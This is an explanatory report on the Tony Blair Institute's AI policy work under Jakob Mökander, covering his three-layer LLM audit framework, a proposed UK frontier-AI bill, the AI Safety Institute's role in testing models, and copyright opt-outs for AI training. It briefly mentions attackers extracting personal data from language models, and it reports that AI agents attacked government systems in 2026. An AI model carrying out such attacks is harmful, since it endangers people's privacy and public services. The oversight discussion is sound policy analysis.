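# The Tony Blair Institute's technology policy under Jakob Mökander, 2024–2025

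## The institute, its technology director and its funding

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit organisation based in London. It publishes policy papers and advises governments, often through teams that work alongside ministers and officials. Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, set it up in 2016 and is its unpaid executive chairman. Between September 2024 and September 2025, TBI published papers on a UK AI bill, on copyright and AI training, on data centres and on public trust in AI. Jakob Mökander, a scholar of AI auditing, was its director of science and technology policy during that period.

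TBI is very large for a British think tank. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation, that it had more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3m. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two established London think tanks, each took in £4.3m in 2023–24, about a twenty-fifth as much. The comparison exaggerates TBI's output of ideas, because most of its work is consultancy. TBI counted more than 150 projects in 36 countries, compared with about 40 papers, commentaries and articles, in its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024).

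The Tony Blair Institute's turnover grew from $81.3m in 2021 to $121.3m in 2022, as UnHerd (2023), a British news site, reported from the accounts. It reached $161.3m in 2024, according to the institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025).

Technology moved to the centre of TBI's work over the same years. In 2020 TBI gave "tech-related support" to one in five of the countries in its portfolio. Geoghegan and Bulman found that by 2022 the share had risen to more than four in five. TBI gave a lower figure for 2023, 62 per cent. For 2024 it counted projects instead of countries and described more than 90 per cent of them as technology-driven. The label is loose and the measures differ, so the exact path is unclear, but the overall trend was clearly upward. In Britain the shift became visible in 2023, when Blair and William Hague, a former leader of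 the rival Conservative Party, launched the *A New National Purpose* reports. TBI called the first report a landmark, and one report in the series proposed a national AI laboratory.

### Mökander and the three-layer audit

Mökander is Swedish and trained as a systems engineer before taking a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, a social science department that studies how technology affects society. Before he joined TBI he was a visiting scholar at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy and a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation, according to *Jakob Mökander*, a profile from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He also holds a fellowship at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, and has worked as a risk consultant at McKinsey and a trade adviser at the Swedish embassy in New Delhi.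 He held the TBI post by September 2024.

Mökander's academic work sets out in detail how to check an AI system. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to those with a stake in it. Earlier AI audits examined one product at a time, such as a recruitment tool or a diagnostic program, against the rules of its sector. This works for systems with a single purpose, but one company trains a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and many others adapt it for different purposes. An auditor cannot tell how the model was made from the finished product alone, or how people will use it from the model alone. The paper therefore proposes audits at three layers.

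In a governance audit, the auditors review the company's management and quality controls, document how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need the fullest access to staff, documents, training data and procedures. Such an audit can find problems that no testing of the model's answers would reveal, such as weak safeguards around a high-risk project that the company prefers not to discuss in public, or careless licensing that lets a model reach people who mean to misuse it.

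A model audit takes place after initial training and before release. It covers at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and information security, meaning how hard it is to extract the training data. Attackers have recovered names and social security numbers from language models. Auditors can estimate how much a model has memorised such rare sequences with a metric called exposure, but they need both the model and its training text. An auditor of a finished product usually has neither, and an auditor of the company would see the data-handling policy but not whether it had worked.

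An application audit examines one product built on the model. It checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses for the model, then assesses the product's effects on people before and after launch. Discrimination belongs in this audit because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, though biases in the training data may be visible earlier. For example, a bias that is harmless in a spell-checker may be unlawful in a tool that ranks job applicants.

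The layers are meant to inform one another. A model audit produces a list of known limitations, and an application audit checks whether the product's developer accounted for them. Logs from applications go back to the company that built the model, and a governance audit checks that the company has a way to use them. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that designs and distributes large language models, and would use application audits more selectively.

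The paper proposes audits that are both external and collaborative, because much of the necessary expertise exists only within the companies, and it acknowledges that people may reasonably doubt how independent such audits are. It leaves aside who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that they lead to action. It also notes that no institutional system for independent audits had yet emerged, and that concepts such as truthfulness are hard to measure. The paper gives a good account of what to inspect but says little about what to do with a company that refuses inspection, which a bill would have to settle.

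### The British setting

Britain had no general AI statute when TBI took up the subject. In 2023 the Conservative government had chosen to leave AI to existing sector regulators, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banking. This arrangement suits general-purpose models badly because they are used in every sector, and audits of single products suit them badly for much the same reason. In November 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its work resembles Mökander's middle layer, though it relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and Peter Kyle took over the Department for Science,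 Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth through AI, and a month later it renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.

On 25 March 2025, Mökander told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that TBI's technology policy had three aims: to foster science and innovation, to speed up the adoption of technology, and to govern new technologies responsibly (*Financing and Scaling UK science and technology*, 2025). He saw "no tensions" between them, since good guardrails create the trust that adoption needs. He gave nuclear energy as an example of a technology whose benefits depend on adequate security. But critics of nuclear regulation blame safety rules for much of the cost and delay of building plants, and legislators drafting a bill on frontier AI would have to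 decide how much delay safety justifies.

Lord Drayson, a member of the committee, asked Mökander in which part of the AI industry Britain could create wealth, given that it had no major model of its own. Mökander named applications for particular industries, above all finance, healthcare, energy and, increasingly, defence. He said these might create more value than training large language models, though training could still matter for security. He was wary of the phrase "sovereign AI", because how sovereign a system is depends on which of its layers one considers. A British company's model may run on an American company's computers, and the American government may have certain rights of access to data even when the data centre is in Britain. In its infrastructure paper of July 2025, TBI took the same view of where Britain could create wealth.

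He also told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that access to data would "really unlock" science and technology, and praised Denmark and the Netherlands for their use of population records. He said it was good that Britain had the best-funded security institute in the world, whatever one thinks of long-term AI safety. In his closing answer, he recommended that the government use tools such as competition law and taxation to make the technology market less concentrated, so that smaller companies had room to grow.

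### Money and access

The main dispute about TBI concerns Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing, including to governments. *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, reported in September 2025 that his personal foundation had given or pledged at least £257m to TBI since 2021. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a longer version of the same investigation, divides the sum into $130m between 2021 and 2023 and $218m in later pledges.

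TBI responds that Ellison is one of many major funders, that donations are "ringfenced" and that there is no conflict of interest. The Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024) records a grant of $1.3m to help Ethiopia's revenue ministry go digital, and a second Gates Foundation page (2025) records $350,000 for work with the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. These sums are small next to Ellison's. TBI's turnover for 2021 to 2023 totalled about $348m, so if Ellison's $130m all counted as income in those years, he supplied more than a third of it.

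For the investigation, reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale spoke to 29 current and former TBI staff and obtained government documents under freedom of information law. They describe TBI and Oracle as working closely together. By 2023 the two organisations were holding joint retreats, and Awo Ablo came to sit on both boards. Former staff told Geoghegan and Bulman that Oracle employees put meetings in their calendars to "scope out opportunities" in the countries where TBI worked. One compared the job to "tech sales". Two recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst in the Africa team who spoke under his own name, said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about power supply and cybersecurity.

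TBI replied that it and Oracle are "two separate entities", that they collaborate to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. It also said that it takes no part in its client governments' procurement and that those governments alone choose their suppliers. In these replies, TBI did not dispute the joint retreats.

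The British part of the investigation is mostly about health records. The National Health Service (NHS) holds data on a whole population going back to 1948. Oracle has earned £1.1bn from the British public sector since the start of 2022. In May 2024 TBI proposed creating a "single front door" to NHS data and hosting the data outside the NHS. After the election the health department gave TBI's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, a role in a working group for its ten-year plan, and both ideas appeared in the plan. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that TBI was arguing for outsourcing rather than for building capacity within the NHS.

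Geoghegan and colleagues also compare two events from February 2025. At a conference in Dubai, Ellison told Blair that governments should unify their data and called the NHS's "fragmented"; two weeks later, a TBI report on a national data library used the same word for Britain's data infrastructure. The coincidence proves little, because TBI had been making a similar case about NHS data since at least May 2024, and Blair had praised unified health records in a video for Oracle in 2022. The two men have shared this opinion for years, as one would expect whether the money bought agreement or agreement attracted the money. An August 2024 paper on the NHS is more awkward for TBI, because in it TBI found "good reasons" for building new health records on an existing system that Oracle runs, and called the use of a system from Palantir, a rival, "a controversial option".

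TBI, which had published its own views on AI policy, paid the salary of its employee Tom Westgarth while he worked in the small DSIT team preparing the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Agência Pública adds that the plan echoes many of TBI's positions. Secondments from outside bodies are common in British government, and the reports do not say which parts of the plan, if any, Westgarth shaped. Blair also lobbied Kyle at a private meeting, telling him that there was "no other solution to productivity" than AI, and in May 2025 Kyle told officials to work with TBI on the data library. The government said that it engages with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes details of ministers' meetings.

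Geoghegan and Bulman write that "there is no suggestion of illegality". The secondment, the working group and Kyle's instruction are matters of record or come from documents, but the account of a sales culture, much of which is about Africa, rests largely on anonymous former staff, some of whom left because of Ellison's influence. In the New Statesman a former senior adviser says that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable"; in the Agência Pública version the same passage includes a sentence about selling Ellison's products to developing economies. None of the three versions names Mökander or discusses the papers on the AI bill, copyright, data centres or public trust. In his evidence to the Lords, he asked for a less concentrated market and pointed out the limits of relying on American computing, which does not fit well with the picture of a lobbyist for Oracle. He and Ellison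 do, however, want much the same thing on joined-up public data.

A year later, Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, reported from internal documents that companies pay from $25,000 a year to belong to TBI's Global Network for Change. Members include Microsoft, Amazon, BP and Uber. In return, TBI offers "networking" at events such as party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". The policy role bears more on TBI's research than the networking does, particularly because some members sell AI and cloud computing. TBI had 21 events on its programme at the Labour conference that month, and about 14 ministers were due to speak at its conference events. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said the network resembled a cash-for-access scheme. TBI denied doing anything improper,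 said it does not lobby for members, and compared the network to the sponsorship other organisations use to cover event costs. It said a "rigorous independence policy" applies to all members and sponsors, but did not answer questions about how much the network had raised.

Five days later, *Tony’s minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported an anonymous source's claim that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. TBI accused the journalists of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and said it would not engage with them further on the matter.

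## The AI bill and the role of the AI Safety Institute

Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI without settling what they would require or who would enforce them. By September 2024, according to press reports, DSIT planned a short bill that would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, funded by the government but run with some independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a six-author position paper of 12 September, gives advice on how to write such a bill.

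Mökander is the first of six authors. Marie Teo was a senior adviser at TBI, and the other four worked at universities. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, also directed public policy at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Robert Trager co-directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Keegan McBride lectured at the Oxford Internet Institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of state at DSIT. Tom Westgarth, the TBI employee who worked on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, helped with the research.

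Nine more people contributed, four of them from companies: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The other five came from research and policy organisations and included Gina Neff, who later criticised TBI's plans for NHS data. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all train large models, so their staff were advising on a law that would probably bind their employers. According to notes in the paper, neither co-authorship nor contribution implies agreement with every point. Some passages are in tension with each other, and the paper does not show which author or company favoured which.

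### Six recommendations, one scheme

Under the recommendations, existing regulators would keep their own fields and get more money, expertise and powers, within a legislative strategy for the whole of AI. As part of this strategy, the government could pass a narrow bill on frontier AI to build up the state's ability to understand and manage risks to public safety. The bill would state principles and leave technical details to departments, regulators and expert bodies. AISI would gain a legal basis and independence, but no enforcement powers. British rules would follow American and European ones as far as possible. Ministers would impose penalties until existing regulators or a new one took over.

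The paper argues that the narrow bill is justified only if the government also funds the existing regulators properly and publishes a timetable for closing other gaps. Educational technology, for instance, has no regulator, and misinformation affects the fields of several. The paper also objects to the name "AI bill", because it suggests more than such a bill would deliver, and proposes "frontier-AI safety bill" or "AISI bill" instead.

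### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose an American company spends $150m training Heron, a fictional model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The company first needs to know whether the law covers Heron. Departments and expert bodies would set the threshold in separate rules, not in the act itself, after consultation, and would update it over time. Heron would exceed it as one of the largest models of its day. A university group adapting a small model would be exempt, because the proposed law is meant to begin with developers who can afford the paperwork.

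The paper's duties for a company above the threshold start from the commitments that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Those companies promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below that level, and have a procedure for any model that exceeded it. Heron's developer might decide, for instance, that the model must not give a novice serious help in breaking into a power company's network. The paper warns that not every such pledge translates easily into law.

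The company is responsible for testing Heron and could run the tests itself or hire an independent firm. The paper expresses hope for a market in such services, which the government could start by promising in advance to buy them. AISI would develop the methods and standards. It could also test Heron itself where that advanced the science, but it would need to clearly justify any request for deeper access, such as to the training data or the model's weights (its parameters). If American officials had already tested Heron for dangers to the public, Britain would not need to repeat the work.

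The company then reports Heron's capabilities and limitations to the government. AISI would have a legal mandate to pass on relevant information, so it could warn the medicines regulator that Heron is unreliable on drug doses before a hospital supplier builds a product on it. The paper cites Mökander's three-layer audit here. Monitoring and incident reporting continue after release, using tools that AISI helps to design.

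If the company released Heron without finishing the network-intrusion test, AISI would report publicly that the company had not complied and give the evidence to a secretary of state, who could impose a penalty. The authors list fines, criminal penalties, a delay to the model's wide release, and exclusion from government contracts or from resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. They doubt that most of these would work well. They write that fines have a limited effect on companies and that Britain would find it hard to block a worldwide release on its own. They would still include the powers in the bill, partly to signal that compliance matters and partly to prepare for stronger enforcement later.

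The penalty is the weakest step in the scheme. A minister deciding whether to fine Heron's developer may also be trying to persuade it to build a data centre in Britain. The authors ask for "safeguards against politicisation" but do not describe any. If the developer has already published Heron's weights, a penalty comes too late because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. But the authors judged that open release had done good so far, and they wanted strong evidence before the government restricted it.

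### Why the authors kept the threshold out of the act

In 2024, the EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, an American executive order used 10^26, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100m. Heron exceeds all three thresholds. Compute has advantages as a test because developers can measure it and it rises with a broad range of abilities.

But the relation between compute and danger changes over time. Suppose that two years later a rival matches Heron's abilities with a fifth of the compute and a fifth of the money, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations and $30m. The new model is as dangerous as Heron but exceeds only the European threshold. A small model trained specifically for a harmful task could fall below all three. The paper therefore predicts a need for "dynamic composite thresholds", which combine several imperfect measures and change over time,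 though it acknowledges that how to define them is an open question. It considers it premature to put any number in primary legislation, which only another act or an express power can amend.

Events soon supported the paper's warning about copying foreign thresholds. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days after the paper came out, and Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. But if a department set the threshold, Parliament would vote without knowing whom the law covers, and a company that wanted to escape it would only have to persuade the department to raise the threshold. The EU took a middle course by stating a number in its act and letting the European Commission amend it. The paper cites Britain's automated vehicles legislation as a model of clear purpose with flexible detail, but an initial figure with a power to change it would have given Parliament more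 to examine.

### Trust, access and enforcement

The authors would keep enforcement away from AISI mainly to preserve trust. AISI relies on companies choosing to show it unreleased models, and a company that expects a fine may show less. They compare AISI with America's National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, respected technical bodies that do not regulate. They also mention the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

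This is plausible, but only for access that depends on goodwill. The medicines regulator sees confidential trial data because a manufacturer cannot sell a drug without the regulator's approval. A legal right of access to models could work in the same way if companies wanted the British market enough to accept the condition. The paper is pessimistic about this. Most AI development happens elsewhere, and the paper warns that measures which only slow a model's arrival in Britain do little for safety.

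The paper's own scheme also weakens the argument from trust, because AISI would monitor compliance, publish the results and supply the evidence for ministers' penalties. Heron's developer could still be penalised for what it told AISI in a candid conversation, even though a minister would sign the order. To protect such conversations, the bill would need to say which information AISI could never use as evidence. The scheme protects trade secrets, but AISI would share other information so that regulators could hold companies to their commitments.

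Later events give some support to both positions. AISI did not become a regulator, and it has kept its access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan 2026), a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also disclosed that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain" access to models before release, so access was not guaranteed even for an institute without powers.

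In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), who opposes new powers, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives a rough measure of how regulation affects a country's access to AI models. Compared with their American releases, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference, it would account for four releases in a hundred. These figures cover products on sale, however, and a company might be more protective of an unfinished model.

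Despite its own caution, the paper notes that companies in other sectors often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. Its long-term answer is to rely on existing regulators. The government had allocated £10m to help them prepare for AI, compared with £400m for AISI until the end of the decade. Regulators have other budgets, and AISI's money was spread over six or seven years, but that was still about £60m a year for a body that would have no enforcement role. The £10m was a single sum for all the regulators. The paper presents the gap as a reason for AISI to be more open about its spending and for the government to fund regulators better. The gap also meant that the paper's enforcement plan depended on a funding decision the Treasury had not made.

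The paper is more plainly inconsistent about whether to regulate models at all. The chapter on scope calls binding commitments and a legal basis for AISI "steps in the right direction". The chapter on enforcement cites the lack of similar action in the United States as a reason not to regulate models "at this stage" and to focus on how people use them. These positions are partly compatible if procedural duties, such as testing and reporting, are separated from limits on what a model may do, since the paper favours the former and considers restrictive rules unjustified for now. But a legal duty to test a model before release still regulates the model. The inconsistency most likely reflects compromise among the paper's six authors and nine contributors.

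The Tony Blair Institute's *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of ’AI Bill’* (2024), a press release issued the following day, takes a firmer line than the paper. It presents the strategy as an alternative to a new cross-cutting regulator and warns against "too much, too soon". The paper leaves room for a new frontier-AI regulator and records disagreement about when to create one. In the press release, Mökander called the narrow bill "a good first step" and said "we must go further", towards transparency and accountability throughout the supply chain. Clark asked for flexibility and praised AISI as a national asset for the science of safety.

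TBI had earlier wanted testing and regulation much closer together. In June 2023, before AISI existed, a report in its *A New National Purpose* series proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and become the "brain" of a British regulator and an international one. The report wanted researchers and regulators to work side by side because controlling AI would remain a research problem. The 2024 paper does not strictly contradict this, since a laboratory can advise a regulator without holding its powers, but it makes the regulator optional and puts it some years off. By then AISI had working relationships with the companies and could lose them, which may explain the change.

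In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, argued instead that voluntary access was too weak a basis for AISI's work. It said AISI should be part of a regulatory system with legal powers to compel access and keep unsafe products off the market. TBI and the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed that testing a model in isolation cannot establish that it is safe, because much depends on who uses it and for what, but they disagreed about whether Britain could make companies cooperate.

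### What became of the bill

The paper suggested that early 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in France, might be the ideal time to introduce the bill. By then the American election would be over, and the EU would not yet have finished its code of practice for general-purpose models, due in April. The paper also advised the government not to rush the bill, though this timing left only about five months for it.

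No AI bill appeared. In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Tony Blair Institute's paper had cautioned against framing the AI institute's role solely in terms of national security, and the change moved partway towards that framing.

By the autumn of 2026, when Andy Burnham was prime minister, AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries and pressure for a law was growing. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), and that copyright law was also an obstacle. Neither point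 addresses models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

Within days Narayan (2026) had changed his emphasis, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The example suits a regulator better than AISI, which has no inspectors' powers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but there was no frontier-AI law to enforce this.

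He meant the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith reads the same clause as a sweeping power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. The clause could cover a model that an energy company relied on, for example. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the clause's reach depends on the rules ministers later write. Mökander and his co-authors had recommended this kind of delegation, but in a bill openly about frontier AI and after thorough consultation. Smith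 complains that Parliament had a single day to examine the clause.

In November a committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models or halt a deployment. The 2024 paper had raised most of these subjects but left many of the details for later. The committee praises AISI but notes that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The AI bill was also meant to make AISI independent in law, but no such bill has passed. The 2024 paper had warned of this outcome. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that never received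 its promised independence, and argued that this had made the body less effective.

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main fear was that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. It also relays a Guardian report that officials think AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. The officials' concern goes further than the 2024 argument of Mökander and his co-authors, who wanted to keep AISI separate from any regulator so that companies would go on trusting it. That separation would achieve nothing if companies withdrew from AISI because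 a regulator existed at all. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

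## Copyright and the training of AI models

In 2026, Narayan named copyright law among the reasons Britain would not build superintelligence. The Tony Blair Institute had complained about copyright law eighteen months earlier. Its *Rebooting Copyright*, published on 2 April 2025, supports a government plan to let companies train AI on published works unless the owners object, and proposes ways to make those objections effective.

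Music Business Worldwide's *Tony Blair’s institute just published an AI report calling for the UK*, a critical commentary from the music trade press, lists Mökander first among the paper's five authors. The others are Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology; Mick Grierson, head of research at the Creative Computing Institute of the University of the Arts London; Kevin Luca Zandermann; and Joseph Bradley. Fernando Garibay, a music producer who has worked with Lady Gaga and U2, wrote the foreword. Those who gave feedback included people from Meta, the British Copyright Council and PRS, which collects royalties for songwriters. Staff of Spawning and ProRata, two companies whose products the paper presents as part of the solution, also contributed.

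### What the law allowed

A company that trains a model in Britain has to copy the works it trains on, and copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Two exceptions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 might apply. Section 28A permits temporary copies, such as those a browser makes to display a page. The copies must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve only to transmit a work or enable its lawful use, and have no economic significance of their own. Section 29A, which dates from 2014, permits computer analysis of works that the user can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research.

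The Tony Blair Institute considers it unclear whether British law lets developers train commercial models on copyrighted work without permission. A developer could argue under section 28A that training copies are temporary and that only the finished model has value, but the government would hardly have needed section 29A if section 28A covered such copying. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies models trained with permission, called the claim of uncertainty misleading, according to The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash*. He has the stronger case on commercial training in Britain. Developers who keep a library of downloaded songs can hardly call the copies transient, and the TBI paper itself describes such a library as "an illegal copy in the true sense". The real uncertainty was about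 models that companies train abroad and then offer in Britain.

In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless the rights holder had opted out in machine-readable form. It preferred the opt-out, which resembles EU law. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this text and data mining (TDM) exception would have let developers copy only works they could lawfully access, and would not have let them distribute the copies. TBI published its paper five weeks after the consultation closed.

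### The case for the exception

TBI begins its argument by comparing training to reading. Analysts sell what they learn from newspapers and owe the newspapers only the price of access. The artist Tracey Emin did not have to pay Louise Bourgeois after seeing her work at the Tate. Mökander and his co-authors conclude that a company should be free to train a model on what anyone can read online, as long as the model does not reproduce the original.

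Newton-Rex replied that the two kinds of learning differ vastly in scale. One admirer of Bourgeois becomes one artist, while a model trained on the work of a million illustrators can supply illustrations to everyone at once. The analogy also leaves out copying, which is what copyright controls. Unlike a gallery visitor, a model sometimes retains a copy of the work. In a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, a Munich court treated song lyrics in an OpenAI model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that some training data can be recovered from models and would rely on filters to keep it out of the output.

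The paper also doubts that developers will make lasting profits from public data, since competition is driving down prices. Newton-Rex pointed to the money that companies such as OpenAI have raised. That money is investment, not profit, but his objection hardly depends on profit, because a business that loses money still has to pay for its supplies.

The paper's next premise is that strict British law would not keep British works out of AI models. Copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where the copying happens applies, so a developer can train a model in America or Japan and offer it in Britain. The evidence supports this, as large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) outside Britain.

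But companies' ability to train abroad also weakens the case for changing the law. They have little reason to move to Britain for an exception, particularly when the country is short of computing power, as TBI acknowledges. The government concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" in where many firms train. British law matters more to small firms that fine-tune foreign models on, for example, a medical publisher's archive, because they are less able to do the work abroad. An exception would help these firms most, but British rights holders also have the best chance of selling licences to them.

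Britain could close the gap by applying its copyright rules to imported models. TBI opposes this because companies might withhold their best tools and because the American government regards strict AI rules as anti-competitive. It says the EU's version of this rule "amounts to an import ban on most frontier-AI models". That appears to be an exaggeration, because the great majority of models in the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures reached the EU without delay. The British government still shared TBI's worry about access, and in 2026 it declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad.

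American law is also less settled and less lenient than this argument requires. Its "fair use" defence depends partly on whether a use harms the market for the original, and more than 70 copyright cases over AI have reached American courts. The TBI paper mentions that Thomson Reuters, an information company, had won one of them against a competitor in legal research. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company won again on appeal in September 2026. A ruling about a direct competitor does not decide the cases about chatbots, but some British rights holders told the government that they preferred American fair use to a European opt-out because they expected courts to interpret fair use narrowly.

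Under TBI's position, which includes no rule on imports, a British musician's opt-out would bind only developers who train in Britain, and few do. TBI proposes to solve this through international agreement. Mökander told The Innovator (*Rebooting Copyright For The Age Of AI*) that harmonised standards "should be top priority", since otherwise countries would compete by relaxing their rules. The exception would take effect at once, but much of the protection would have to wait until other countries agreed.

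### One song on three websites

Suppose a singer, Mara, records a song she wrote with a friend. She puts it on her website, a fan copies it to a blog, and a radio station keeps it in an online archive. Mara does not want anyone to train AI on it.

Mara's main tool is robots.txt, a text file that sets out which parts of a site are open to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Compliance is voluntary. Even a crawler that complies can still take the song from the fan's blog, because Mara's file applies only to her own web address. The radio station decides what its own file allows. Her friend owns part of the composition and may be happy for AI companies to use it, in which case it is unclear whether the song is opted out.

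Mara also wants people to find her concerts through search engines, so she cannot block every crawler. The file lets her refuse crawlers by name but not by purpose. She has to find the names of each AI company's crawlers, sometimes several per company, and keep the list up to date. Google offers a separate opt-out for its Gemini chatbot, but the crawler behind its search results also supplies the AI summaries above them. To keep her pages out of the summaries, Mara would have to remove them from a search engine with nearly 90 per cent of the market.

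Opt-outs can also fail because of timing. A crawler adds the address of Mara's song to a dataset in January, and she opts out in March. A developer using the January dataset downloads the song in June and trains a model on it in September. Unless the developer checks again for opt-outs, it will miss hers. If it had trained the model in February, her opt-out would have come too late, though the Tony Blair Institute finds this less worrying because old models quickly fall out of use.

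The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the robots.txt standard, has been working on a version that would let Mara refuse AI training and still allow search. By March 2026 its working group had not agreed how to treat AI systems that look up pages while answering a question. Mara could also attach her refusal to the audio file so that each copy includes it, but the UK government notes that such labels can be removed and that platforms do not apply them consistently.

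### Registries, checks and disclosure

Under TBI's scheme, a developer that found the song on the fan's blog would have to check whether Mara had opted it out anywhere else. She would list the copies in a registry such as Spawning's Do Not Train, which the developer's software would check. The developer would repeat the check each time it trained a model, so it would respect the March opt-out in the September run.

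This would solve much of the technical problem, but Mara would still have to find the blog and show that the song was hers. The authors expect copy-detection tools, such as YouTube's, to do most of the searching and AI agents to do the rest. Developers dislike repeated checks. OpenAI warned the government of "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining", and AI companies generally wanted an opt-out to count only if it was in place when they first acquired a work.

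Mara also needs a way to find out whether a company has ignored her. TBI suggests that each developer put a small program on its website where she could enter an address and see whether the developer's rules would have allowed it to take the page. It rejects a public list of every web address a developer has used, because tens of billions of entries would be expensive for small companies to host and rights holders would have to search the lists of tens of thousands of models. But with the program, Mara would still have to visit the websites of tens of thousands of developers. It would show whether the rules allowed a company to take her page, not whether the company took it, and it would miss data bought from someone who ignored the rules.

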